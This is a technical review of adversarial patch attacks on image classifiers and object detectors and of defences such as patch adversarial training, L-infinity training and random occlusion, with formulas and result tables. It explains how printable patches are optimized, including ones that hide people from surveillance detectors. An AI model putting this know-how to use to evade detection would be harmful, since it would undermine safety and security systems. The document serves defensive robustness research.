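# Adversarial training against patch attacks on image classifiers and object detectors

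## Patch attacks and the idea of training against them

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers one region of an image and causes a computer-vision model to make mistakes. An attacker finds the pattern by optimization, usually using a copy of the model, and can print it on paper, card or cloth. Image classifiers return one label, such as "banana", for a whole picture, and object detectors draw a labeled box around every object they find. A patch can change a classifier's label or make a detector miss the person holding the patch.

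Earlier adversarial examples changed every pixel of a digital image by an amount too small for people to notice. Such changes are hard to make to a physical scene in front of a camera, but an attacker can easily hold up a printed patch.

One defence is to train the model on patched images with their correct labels, so that it learns to answer correctly despite the patch. This defence, called patch training here, is a form of adversarial training in which the patches are optimized against the current model throughout training. Researchers have worked on it since about 2019, at first almost entirely for classifiers. How well it protects the model depends on which patches are found during training, and therefore on how the attack works.

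### Patches against classifiers

The best-known demonstration comes from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a standard classifier of the time, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a sticker printed with an optimized pattern and took the picture again, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. As a control, they pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster into test images. This was far less effective than the optimized pattern, so the sticker's effect was not just that of adding a toaster to the scene.

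They believed the attack works because each photograph in a classification dataset has only one correct label, even if it shows several items. The network therefore has to learn to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. They did not test this explanation separately.

To compute such a pattern, treat the image as an array $x$ of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Let $d$ be an array of the same shape that holds the patch's colours, and let $m$ be a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The patched image is

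$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot d$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. Inside the patch the original pixel drops out and the patch's colour replaces it. Outside, the image stays as it was.

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, used patches of 8×8 pixels on the 32×32 photographs of CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Such a patch covers 64 of 1,024 pixels, or 6.25% of the image. With three colour channels per pixel, the attacker can set 192 of the image's 3,072 values anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas a typical invisible attack may alter all 3,072, but each by only about 0.03. Rao and colleagues also kept the patch out of the central 10×10 block, so that it could not fool the classifier simply by covering the object. This restriction did little to protect an undefended network, which got 9.7%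 of clean test images wrong but could be made to fail on all 1,000 of the images they attacked with a patch in the border region.

The usual way to find good values for $d$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's probability for the correct label $y$ shrinks. One step goes as follows. Paste the current patch into the image, run the model and compute the loss. Backpropagation then gives the gradient, which tells the attacker for each of the 192 values whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Keep only the sign of each entry, move every value by a fixed step $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the result to the range of real colours:

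$$d \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(d + \epsilon\, m\odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_d L)\right)$$

With a step of 0.05, a value of 0.60 with a positive gradient becomes 0.65. A value of 0.98 would become 1.03, so clipping sets it to 1. This clipping is the "projection" in the method's name. The "descent" is on the negative loss, because the attacker is trying to increase the loss. Attacks with invisible perturbations use the same loop, but their projection brings the image back to within a small distance of the original.

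PGD requires the model's weights and gradients, which makes it a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs.

### One image or many, any error or a chosen one

Rao and colleagues compute a new patch for each picture. This image-specific patch is a harder test for a defence than a universal patch such as the toaster sticker, which is a single pattern optimized to work on many images. Optimizing a universal patch requires only a small change to the algorithm. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a version of PGD that averages the loss over a set of images before each step, drawing a new random sample each time if the set is large. Universal patches are more practical for attackers, who don't need to know the scene in advance and can share the file for others to print. However, Brown and colleagues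 note that their universal patches had to be much larger than a perturbation that only needs to work on one image at one known position.

The sticker was also targeted, meaning that it pushed the classifier towards one chosen label. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains that papers proposing defences mostly test against untargeted attacks because a model that resists all of them also resists all targeted ones. Resistance to targeted attacks does not guarantee resistance to untargeted ones.

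A printed patch has to survive changes of angle, distance and light as well. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by averaging over random transformations, a method they named Expectation Over Transformation. At each step the attacker draws new random rotations, scalings, brightness changes and so on, applies them, and follows the gradient of the average result. Their demonstration was a 3D-printed turtle with an adversarial surface pattern. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. Brown and colleagues took over the idea and wrote their objective as

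$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

Here $A$ applies the transformation $t$ to the patch $p$ and pastes the result into image $x$ at location $l$, $\hat y$ is the target label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random images, transformations and locations. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

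### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses, a minimum over weights of a maximum over attacks. They wrote it for invisible perturbations. For patches, with $f$ the classifier and $w$ its weights, it becomes

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{m,\,d}\; L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot d;\, w),\, y\big)\right]$$

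The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the patch that does the most harm on a given image with the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the patched images. For each batch, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, pastes the resulting patches into the images, and updates the weights using the true labels. Because each update changes the weights, the attack has to run again for the next batch, which is why the method takes so much computation. Rao and colleagues add the loss on clean images to the objective and fill half of each batch with clean images, so that the model stays accurate when no patch is present.

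If the inner maximum is small, no patch of the permitted kind can do much damage, including patches nobody has thought of. This guarantee requires the true maximum, but PGD finds only a local one. Mądry and colleagues examined this problem in their own setting by restarting PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The local maxima they found were far apart but had very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that a model trained against PGD would resist other gradient-based attacks.

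That evidence is about perturbations spread over the whole image and needs checking before it is applied to patches, where the maximum is taken over the mask as well as the colours. Colours can be adjusted in small steps using the gradient, but mask entries are either 0 or 1, so to learn whether a patch would do more harm two pixels to the left, the attacker has to move it there and run the model again. An 8×8 square fits into a 32×32 image at 625 positions, or 336 if it has to stay clear of the central 10×10 block, and the best colours at one position may not be the best at another. A full PGD run at every position would multiply the computation for each training example several hundredfold, so practical methods choose positions at random or search only a few of them. Training won't fix a weakness at a position the search keeps missing. Tramèr and colleagues argue more generally that if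 the attack used in training doesn't reliably find adversarial examples, the finished model will not withstand a stronger attack.

The standard measure of success for a classifier is robust test error, the share of test images that the model gets wrong either clean or under attack. Rao and colleagues restart the attack on each image 33 times from different random patches and count the image as an error if any attempt succeeds. The measured error therefore depends on how thorough the attack is, so a low value can mean either a robust model or a weak attack.

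For the same reason, reviewers of this literature ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends asking, once a defence is fixed, what attack could possibly defeat it. Even defences that have been tested adaptively can fail. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had already gone through some adaptive test, and broke every one with simpler attacks than the original papers had tried. Patch-trained models are easier to test because they are ordinary networks with different weights. They have no filter in front that might block the gradients, so a tester can run PGD on them directly. The test may still be inadequate if it uses too few steps, restarts or positions.

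### Hiding people from detectors

An attacker has more outputs to suppress in a detector than in a classifier. YOLOv2, the target of much of the early work, processes the image in one pass and reduces it to a grid 32 times coarser than the input. Each grid cell proposes five boxes. For each box, the network outputs a position, a width and height, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and one score per class. A 416×416 image yields a 13×13 grid with 845 candidate boxes, several of which may cover the same person. To hide that person, the attacker must lower the scores of all the boxes that cover them. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) say in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* that patches made for classifiers usually fail against detectors because one very salient object does not stop the detector from finding the others.

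Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, therefore optimized a patch against the detector itself. Their patch is a square of about 40 cm on a piece of cardboard, which a person holds in front of the body. They ran YOLOv2 over Inria, a set of pedestrian photographs, to get a box for each person, pasted the current patch into the centre of every box with random rotation (up to 20 degrees each way), scaling, noise, brightness and contrast, and ran the detector again. With the network's weights frozen, they adjusted the patch to lower the total loss

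$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

$L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score in the patched image, and lowering it hides people from the detector. The other two terms keep the pattern usable in print. $L_{nps}$, the non-printability score, adds up the distance from each patch pixel $p$ to the nearest colour $c$ in a set $C$ of printable colours, $\sum_{p}\min_{c\in C}|p-c|$. $L_{tv}$, the total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. A pixel that differs by $a$ from the one below it and by $b$ from the one to its right adds $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ to the total. The total is low for smooth colour transitions and high for fine noise, which a camera would blur. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were set by trial.

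At a fixed confidence threshold, recall (the share of people the detector finds) fell from 100% to 26.46%. The starting figure is 100% because the reference boxes came from the same detector. A square of random noise in the same place left recall at 87.14%, so most of the drop comes from the patch's pattern rather than from covering part of the image. The drop also depended heavily on which score the patch lowered. Recall was 77.58% with a patch that lowered only the score for the class "person", and 39.31% with one that lowered the product of class score and objectness. Thys and colleagues observed that lowering the class score tends to switch the detection to another class, and one of their patches came out looking like a teddy bear. The attack worked poorly when the patch was off-centre, and it did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, which has a quite different architecture.

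Patch attacks still largely work on newer detectors, though some details have changed. YOLOv10 no longer has an objectness score, so the attack in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) lowers the confidence for the class "person" instead. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports that an attack using only the detectors' output scores strongly suppresses detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and substantially suppresses those by the transformer-based detector YOLOS.

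Recall at one threshold is a partial measure because a detector's operator can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. Most papers report average precision (AP), which covers all thresholds. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box sufficiently, as measured by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The evaluator goes through the predictions from most to least confident, recording precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) against recall. AP is the area under that curve, which benchmarks smooth in slightly different ways. Suppose a test set contains four people and the detector returns four boxes, of which the first, second and fourth most confident are correct. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75. The person the detector misses contributes 0, and the average over the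 four is 0.69. If a patch hides two of the three people the detector found, AP can be at most 0.25.

AP50 is AP with a required overlap of 0.5. Bayer and colleagues average AP over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower numbers for the same detector, so figures from different papers are often not comparable. Some of the drop in AP under a patch attack can come from occlusion alone. In Bayer and colleagues' control, plain grey squares on people lowered the AP of an undefended YOLOv10 from 0.59 to 0.52. An optimized patch can lower AP far more. *Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tested the attack of Thys and colleagues against YOLOv2 on the Inria test photographs, and AP for persons fell from 88.13% to 33.93%.

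Patch training carries over to detectors with the same minimum over a maximum. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, write it as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|d\odot M\|_\infty\le\beta} L_d\big(f_\theta(x+d\odot M),\, y\big)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L_d$ is the detector's own training loss, covering both boxes and labels, and $\beta$ is now the largest change that the attack may make to any pixel value. The patch here adds to the image instead of replacing part of it, but with $\beta$ at 1 it can still produce any colour. The mask $M$ may contain a patch in every box, so a street scene with ten pedestrians has ten positions to choose where a classifier's image has one. If the mask covers the whole image and $\beta$ shrinks to about 4/255, the same formula describes ordinary adversarial training against invisible perturbations.

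## Whether ordinary adversarial training already protects against patches

The easiest way to defend a model against patches would be to reuse the adversarial training developed for invisible perturbations, because code and many trained networks are already public. If this training also stopped patches, there would be no need to train on them. It usually limits the $L_\infty$ norm of the perturbation, the largest change to any single value in the image, to a small bound $\epsilon$, typically 4/255 or 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

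### How far apart the two attacks are

The $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, measures how far an attack takes the image in total. On a CIFAR10 image, with its 3,072 values, an $L_\infty$ attack with $\epsilon$ at 8/255 reaches at most $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx 1.7$. An 8×8 patch changes only 192 of those values but can reach $\sqrt{192}\approx 13.9$, eight times as much. (A patch gets that far only if it replaces pure black or white values with their opposites. On a mid-grey image the limit is half of this, 6.9.)

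For a patch covering a share $a$ of the image, the ratio of the two distances is $\sqrt{a}/\epsilon$ at any resolution. The distances are equal when $a=\epsilon^2$, which is about 0.1% of the image, or one pixel in a CIFAR10 photograph.

A model that resists every $L_\infty$ perturbation could still fail against a patch, because a patch can turn a white pixel black and an $L_\infty$ perturbation can't. A model that resists every patch could also fail against an $L_\infty$ perturbation, which can change pixels that a patch doesn't cover.

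There is still reason to expect ordinary adversarial training to help somewhat against patches. For very small changes, an $L_\infty$ attack raises the loss by roughly $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss for value $i$. Training against the attack therefore shrinks the gradients, which also makes it harder for a patch to raise the loss. If the gradients were equally large everywhere, this estimate would make the patch only twice as strong as the $L_\infty$ attack, because its possible changes sum to 192 rather than 96. But the estimate doesn't settle whether the training helps, because the gradient describes the loss only close to the original image, and a patch moves its pixels far from there. The attacker can also put the patch where the gradients are largest.

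Brown and colleagues warned in 2017 that defences built for small perturbations might not hold against their stickers. As an example, they noted that perturbations larger than those used in training could still fool networks adversarially trained on handwritten digits.

### Tests on classifiers

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether ordinary adversarial training protects against two known attacks. In one, an adversarial pattern on the frames of a person's glasses makes a face-recognition network misidentify the wearer. In the other, small stickers on a stop sign make a classifier classify it as a different sign. Both attacks were white-box and untargeted. Wu and colleagues added the frames and stickers to images digitally rather than printing them.

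Their face network classified ten celebrities with 98.94% accuracy, and the eyeglass frames covered 6.5% of each picture. They trained versions of it with $L_\infty$ bounds of 4/255 and 8/255. Training at 16/255 made no progress, so they also tried a curriculum that starts at 4/255 and doubles the bound in stages up to 32/255. The network trained directly at 8/255 was the most robust to the glasses, but a strong attack reduced its accuracy to below 40%, and its accuracy on clean faces was below 70%. The curriculum networks were generally much more accurate on clean faces and much less accurate against the glasses. Running 50 PGD steps in the inner attack instead of 7 made almost no difference, so a weak inner attack probably doesn't explain the poor robustness.

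The results on stop signs were only a little better. After 1,000 attack steps, the undefended network classified 25% of the signs correctly, and the best $L_\infty$-trained network, which used a curriculum up to 16/255, classified 42.5% correctly. That is a difference of seven signs in a test set of 40.

Wu and colleagues also tried randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image (1,000 in this case) and returns the most common answer. This defence works best against perturbations with a small $L_2$ norm. Its accuracy against the stickers was 62.5%, clearly higher than with $L_\infty$ training. Against the glasses, its accuracy was below 20% even when the attack was fairly weak.

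They considered two explanations for these failures. Attacks on the whole image may be so strong that the networks never learn to resist them, or the networks may learn to resist them but gain little protection against patches. To find out which, they attacked the curriculum networks with the kind of perturbation used in their training. Under a 20-step attack at 8/255, the traffic-sign network with a curriculum up to 16/255 kept 86.76% accuracy, compared with 24.65% for the undefended network. For faces, the figures were 73.62% and 0%. The curriculum networks had learned to resist whole-image attacks, which favours the second explanation.

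For faces, protection did not transfer in the reverse direction either. Networks trained on optimized rectangles had no accuracy left on faces under the 8/255 attack, the same as the undefended network. On traffic signs, the same kind of training helped somewhat, with accuracy of up to 46.86%, compared with 24.65% for the undefended network.

Difficulty probably also plays a part. The curriculum up to 32/255 left the sign network with only 65.63% accuracy on clean images. The comparison also omits the face network trained directly at 8/255, which did best against the glasses and had lost a lot of accuracy on clean images.

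The appendix to the same paper reports a less expected result from tests with targeted universal patches. With a patch covering 5% of the face image, the undefended network was 80.69% accurate, while the eight $L_\infty$-trained networks scored between 21.80% and 57.38%. Lower clean accuracy can't fully explain this, since one of the eight scored 97.89% on clean faces and 52.49% with the patch. When the patch covered 20% of the image, the $L_\infty$-trained networks did better than the undefended one, but all of them were below 30%. On traffic signs, by contrast, the network trained with a curriculum up to 16/255 was more accurate than the undefended one at every patch size, for instance 86.93% against 75.87% at 5%.

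Results on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, are also mixed. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made ten universal patches, each covering about 5% of the picture, by attacking three older, undefended networks together. They pasted the patches into 5,000 test images with random shifts and rotations, then tested 127 other models and variants on these images, including three ResNet-50 networks with $L_\infty$ adversarial training.

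The patches lowered the accuracy of these three robust networks by 13 to 15.5 percentage points, and that of three ordinary networks by 19.6 to 28.4 points. But the ordinary networks had started higher, and one, MobileNet, still had 54.1% accuracy with the patches, more than any robust network. Two networks trained on far more data lost less than 9 points without any adversarial training. The clearest benefit of adversarial training was that the robust networks gave the attacker's chosen label for at most 0.5% of the images, compared with 1.7% to 10.6% for the ordinary networks.

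This is an easy test because the attacker never saw the models under attack. The patches almost never produced the attacker's chosen labels, but this may be partly because patches made for undefended networks transfer badly to robust ones. Pintor and colleagues call the benchmark a quick approximation and say that attacking the model itself would be more accurate.

### Tests on detectors

Detectors have been tested against stronger attacks, and some of the results are much better. Li and colleagues used $L_\infty$ training as a baseline for PBCAT, their method of training detectors on patches and faint noise together. They took the baseline from an earlier paper by Li, Chen and Hu (2023). *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* trained detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, with perturbations of up to 4/255. The two papers share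 their first and last authors.

All the attacks in the table below are white-box. The first puts a separately optimized patch on every object in the COCO test images, and each patch covers 1% to 5% of the object's bounding box. The second applies the universal patch of Thys and colleagues to people in the Inria photographs. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are adversarial textures, patterns that cover most of a person's clothing. Li and colleagues tested them on computer-rendered people in front of photographed backgrounds. All figures are AP50 in percent.

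| Detector | Training | Patch on every object | Universal patch on people | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ordinary | 18.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | $L_\infty$ | 30.7 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| FCOS | ordinary | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | $L_\infty$ | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| DN-DETR | ordinary | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | $L_\infty$ | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

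On Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, the training helped against all four attacks. On FCOS, which finds objects in a single pass, it raised AP50 under both textures and under the patches on every object, but lowered it from 53.9 to 29.9 under the universal patch. On DN-DETR, which is built on a transformer, it helped against both kinds of patch but not against the textures.

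The drop on FCOS is hard to explain. All three detectors use the same ResNet-50 to extract features, so the cause must be elsewhere, perhaps in how FCOS turns features into boxes. The attack that became more effective was universal, as with the small patches on faces. Two cases do not establish a pattern, but they are a good reason to test with both universal and image-specific patches.

Li and colleagues write that $L_\infty$ training did better than every defence in their comparison that does not use adversarial training. Their Faster R-CNN results support this for textures, where none of those ten defences scored above 6.0. Against the universal patch, however, two of the ten scored higher than $L_\infty$ training, which reached 56.1. SAC reached 57.1 and Jedi 64.4, and both try to find the patch and remove it before detection.

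Li, Chen and Hu measured clean AP50 over all 80 object categories of COCO and found that the training lowered it from 62.2 to 49.3 for Faster R-CNN and by about as much for the other two detectors. On clean Inria photographs, where pedestrians are easy to find, AP50 for Faster R-CNN fell only from 96.2 to 95.9. A user who needs to find only people might accept the COCO loss, but it is large for a general detector.

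### How much the backbone contributes

A detector's backbone, often a ResNet-50, turns the image into features, and the remaining layers turn the features into boxes and labels. Developers normally train the backbone on ImageNet first and then train the whole detector on images labeled with boxes. Earlier work on robust detectors had used adversarial examples only in the second stage, but Li, Chen and Hu started from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet.

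They compared ordinary and robust backbones on PASCAL VOC, a detection dataset with 20 categories, using Faster R-CNN and an $L_\infty$ attack of 8/255 on the classification loss. Adversarial training gave an AP50 of 19.0 under attack and 58.5 on clean images with an ordinary backbone, and 32.2 and 69.7 with the robust one. The choice of loss for the inner attack made little difference, as three versions scored between 18.2 and 19.1 with an ordinary backbone and between 30.8 and 32.2 with a robust one.

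An ordinary backbone was still far behind after ten times as much adversarial training on the detection data. The later training can also destroy the robustness a backbone starts with. When Li, Chen and Hu trained the backbone at the same learning rate as the rest of the detector, using AdamW, AP50 under attack was only 21.2. It was 32.2 when the backbone's learning rate was ten times lower, and 30.0 when the backbone was frozen.

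They suggest that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers of a network, so it is best to suppress it early. The later layers have little chance of correcting a perturbation that the backbone has already amplified.

All of these are $L_\infty$ attacks. For patches, the best available comparison is in the PBCAT paper, which includes a second $L_\infty$ baseline called MTD. Li and colleagues trained MTD without a robust backbone and with a somewhat different loss for the inner attack. On Faster R-CNN under the universal patch, the undefended detector scored 37.3, MTD 54.6, and the baseline with a robust backbone 56.1, so most of the gain against this patch does not depend on the backbone. The same is true of AdvCaT, where MTD scored 34.5 and the robust-backbone baseline 39.6. Against AdvTexture, however, MTD scored only 1.4, compared with 30.5 for the robust-backbone baseline.

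The two baselines differ in both loss and backbone, but the loss made so little difference on PASCAL VOC that the backbone is the more likely cause of the gap on AdvTexture. A robust backbone doesn't guarantee protection against textures, however, since DN-DETR also had one and scored 0.0.

Li and colleagues say that successful adversarial training of detectors requires a robust backbone, but their own MTD result doesn't support so strong a claim for the universal patch. They left out YOLO detectors because these use custom backbones, and nobody had published robust versions of those backbones. The omission is important because much of the research on patch attacks uses YOLO.

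### Training against several kinds of perturbation

If mismatch is the problem, one remedy is to train against several kinds of attack together. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) extends the inner maximum to a union of sets, $\Delta=\bigcup_{p}\Delta_{p}$, where each $\Delta_p$ holds the perturbations that are small in one norm. The simplest version runs a separate attack for each norm and combines the results, for example by keeping the most harmful one. Training against three kinds of attack takes about three times as long as training against one.

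Training on several kinds of perturbation takes longer and still does not fully protect against each one. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports that networks trained this way were less robust to each kind than networks trained on that kind alone. For most images, the networks trained on several kinds resisted either all of them or none.

The $L_0$ attack, which may change a fixed number of pixels by any amount, is the closest norm-based attack to a patch, though its pixels don't have to be next to each other. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) includes a test of this attack on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. When the attack could change 15 pixels, an ordinary network had a robust test error of 99.1%. Standard adversarial training only reduced this to about 95%. A network trained against several norms reached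 74.2%, but its error on clean digits was 1.8%, up from 0.4%.

The method named in this last paper's title trains the network to have low confidence on perturbed images, so that it can reject them. The tests include adversarial frames, which are patterns around the image border. When the network had to classify every image, its robust test error under this attack was 95.4%. When it could reject images below a confidence threshold, set to keep 99% of the clean digits it classified correctly, the error was 0.2%. Rejection may thus carry over to new attacks better than correct classification does. However, MNIST is a very easy dataset, and rejecting an image is not enough when a car is approaching a stop sign and has to identify it.

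Training a detector on both faint noise and patches can work better than training on either alone. When Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN only on simple square patches at random places, its AP50 under the universal patch was 35.4, slightly lower than the undefended detector's. Adding $L_\infty$ noise to the same training raised this to 72.8, compared with 56.1 for $L_\infty$ training alone. Against the two textures, though, the combination scored lower than $L_\infty$ training alone until they also used gradients to choose the patch areas.

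### When it is a sensible starting point

Starting with $L_\infty$ training makes the most sense for a detector with a common backbone such as ResNet-50. Robust weights for the backbone are free to download, and a version of the inner attack that needs less compute keeps the rest of the training manageable. On eight NVIDIA 3090 graphics cards, that training took 34 hours for Faster R-CNN, 26 for FCOS and 32 for DN-DETR. The trained detector already has some protection against most of the attacks in the table, and patch training can continue from the same backbone, as PBCAT does. For a detector with a custom backbone, the developer would have to do the adversarial pre-training first, which Li, Chen and Hu estimate takes three to four times as much compute as ordinary pre-training.

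A classifier that has to withstand small patches gains less from $L_\infty$ training. On faces, this training made the network more vulnerable to such patches. It also often lowers clean accuracy, whereas Rao and colleagues found no such loss with patch training on small images. In either case, the developer should attack the trained model with patches before relying on it and compare the results with those of the undefended model. On FCOS, a test with only image-specific patches would have shown an improvement and missed the 24-point drop under the universal patch.

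## Random occlusion as a cheap substitute

Covering part of each training image with an unoptimized block takes even less computation. The block requires no gradients and adds almost nothing to the training time. Three versions are well known. All were designed mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and none was meant as a defense against adversarial patches.

### What the three methods cover

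DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, set a square of each training image to zero. They centre the square on a random pixel and pick a new one each time the image comes up. On CIFAR10 the square measures 16×16 pixels, a quarter of the image, but part of it may fall outside the frame, so a square centred in a corner covers only about a sixteenth. They found this overhang critical for good accuracy, and they think the network needs to train on some images that are almost whole. Cutout lowered a ResNet-18's error on clean CIFAR10 images from 4.72% to 3.99%.

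Random Erasing (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, 2017) replaces a rectangle in each image with random pixel values, with a probability of one half. The rectangle covers 2% to 40% of the image. Filling it with the average colour of ImageNet works about as well, and both work better than black or white. For detectors, Zhong and colleagues place the rectangles anywhere in the image, inside each object's box, or both.

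CutMix fills the hole with the same region of another training image and mixes the labels by area. If part of a cat photograph covers 40% of a dog photograph, the label becomes 60% dog and 40% cat. CutMix draws the share at random between 0 and 1. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method lowered the error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 23.68% to 21.40%, compared with 22.93% for Cutout.

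### Missing evidence and false evidence

DeVries and Taylor wanted to prepare networks for partly hidden objects. A network often trained on images of cats with their heads hidden has to learn to use the legs, the fur and the surroundings too. This might also help against patches, because a patch covers only one region and the network may be able to recognize the object without it.

A blank block only removes evidence, while an optimized patch adds evidence for a wrong answer. Suppose a simplified classifier adds up points from 16 equal regions of a cat photograph, and each region contributes one point for "cat" over "dog", for a total of 16. A blank block over one region lowers the total to 15, which is still clearly "cat". A patch in the same region might contribute −20, which would bring the total to −5 and change the answer to "dog". Training on blank blocks encourages the network to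 spread its evidence over many regions, but it doesn't limit how many points a single region can take away.

Filling the block with random pixels doesn't change this much. Suppose an 8×8 patch has 192 values, all starting at mid-grey, and the loss is equally sensitive to each. An attacker can move every value by 0.5 in the harmful direction, for a total change of 96. Random changes go in both directions and mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of $\sqrt{192}\times 0.29\approx 4$. This estimate holds only where the loss is close to linear, but it shows why a network could train on millions of random blocks, none of which resembled an optimized patch.

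CutMix comes closer to a patch attack because the pasted region contains real evidence for another class. The mixed label trains the network to give that class a probability proportional to the region's area, which should keep a small region from dominating the prediction. However, the pasted regions come from ordinary photographs, and Brown and colleagues' sticker was far more effective than an ordinary picture of a toaster.

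A network can cope well with missing evidence and still be misled by false evidence. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and process them together. The transformers were more robust when some squares were corrupted with natural disturbances such as noise, but more vulnerable when the content of the squares was optimized to cause errors. The second result may matter less for printed patches. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that the optimized patches had to line up exactly with the transformer's squares, and that a shift of one pixel could make the attack much less successful.

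### Random blocks against optimized patches

Rao and colleagues tested random occlusion as a baseline for their adversarial patch training. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR10 and another on GTSRB, a German collection of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, with blocks of random pixel values at random places in the images. They then attacked the networks with optimized 8×8 patches. The table gives the error in percent, with 33 attempts per image in each attack.

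| Attack | CIFAR10, normal training | CIFAR10, random blocks | GTSRB, normal training | GTSRB, random blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Patch at one fixed place | 99.9 | 94.5 | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| Patch at random places | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.4 | 69.2 |
| Patch with optimized position | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 79.9 |

The random blocks slightly improved accuracy on clean images, as expected from the work on Cutout. Against the full attack, which also optimizes the patch's position, they did not help on CIFAR10. On traffic signs they prevented about a fifth of the errors, but the attack still succeeded on most of the images. Networks that Rao and colleagues trained on optimized patches at varying positions did far better on both datasets.

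An attack with fewer steps would have made the CIFAR10 network trained with random blocks look much more robust. With patches at random places and three attempts per image, its robust test error was 54.7% after 10 attack steps, 76.1% after 25, 93.8% after 100 and 97.5% after 1,000. The normally trained network's error was 96.9% after 10 steps. The gap between the two networks was therefore 42.2 percentage points after 10 steps, but only 2.5 after 1,000.

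The random blocks therefore mostly slowed the attack. This is probably because the attack starts from random pixel values, which this network has learned to ignore, so it needs more steps to reach a harmful pattern. More attempts also helped the attacker. Thirty attempts of 100 steps, the same total as three of 1,000, raised the error to 99.4%.

Rao and colleagues suggest that traffic signs gained more from random blocks than CIFAR10 did because the position of a patch may matter more than its content on the sign dataset. A patch near the top left corner caused an error of only 12.5% in the normally trained sign network, but patches at random places caused 95.4%, so the attacker has to find the right place. Random blocks cover all the permitted places during training. A sign network trained on optimized patches at a single fixed place had an error of 85.6% under randomly placed patches, compared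 with 69.2% for the network trained with random blocks. On CIFAR10, a patch at the fixed place fooled the normally trained network on nearly every image, so there was little to gain from training on other places.

The signs may also be part of the reason. All signs of one class share a standard design, whereas pictures of cats and ships vary much more. The attack also could not touch the central 10×10 pixels, where much of the symbol usually is, so a network that relies more on the centre after seeing many blocks around it would lose little accuracy. Nobody in this work tested that explanation, and it would not apply to an attacker who can put a sticker in the middle of a sign.

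### Larger images and detectors

Yun and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the whole image in a single large step of the kind PGD repeats. Accuracy under this attack was 8.2% for the ordinary network, 11.5% with Cutout and 31.0% with CutMix. They say CutMix significantly improves robustness. But these figures provide very little evidence about robustness to patches, because FGSM makes small changes everywhere, and its one step is an even weaker test than the 10 steps that made the CIFAR10 network look more robust than it was.

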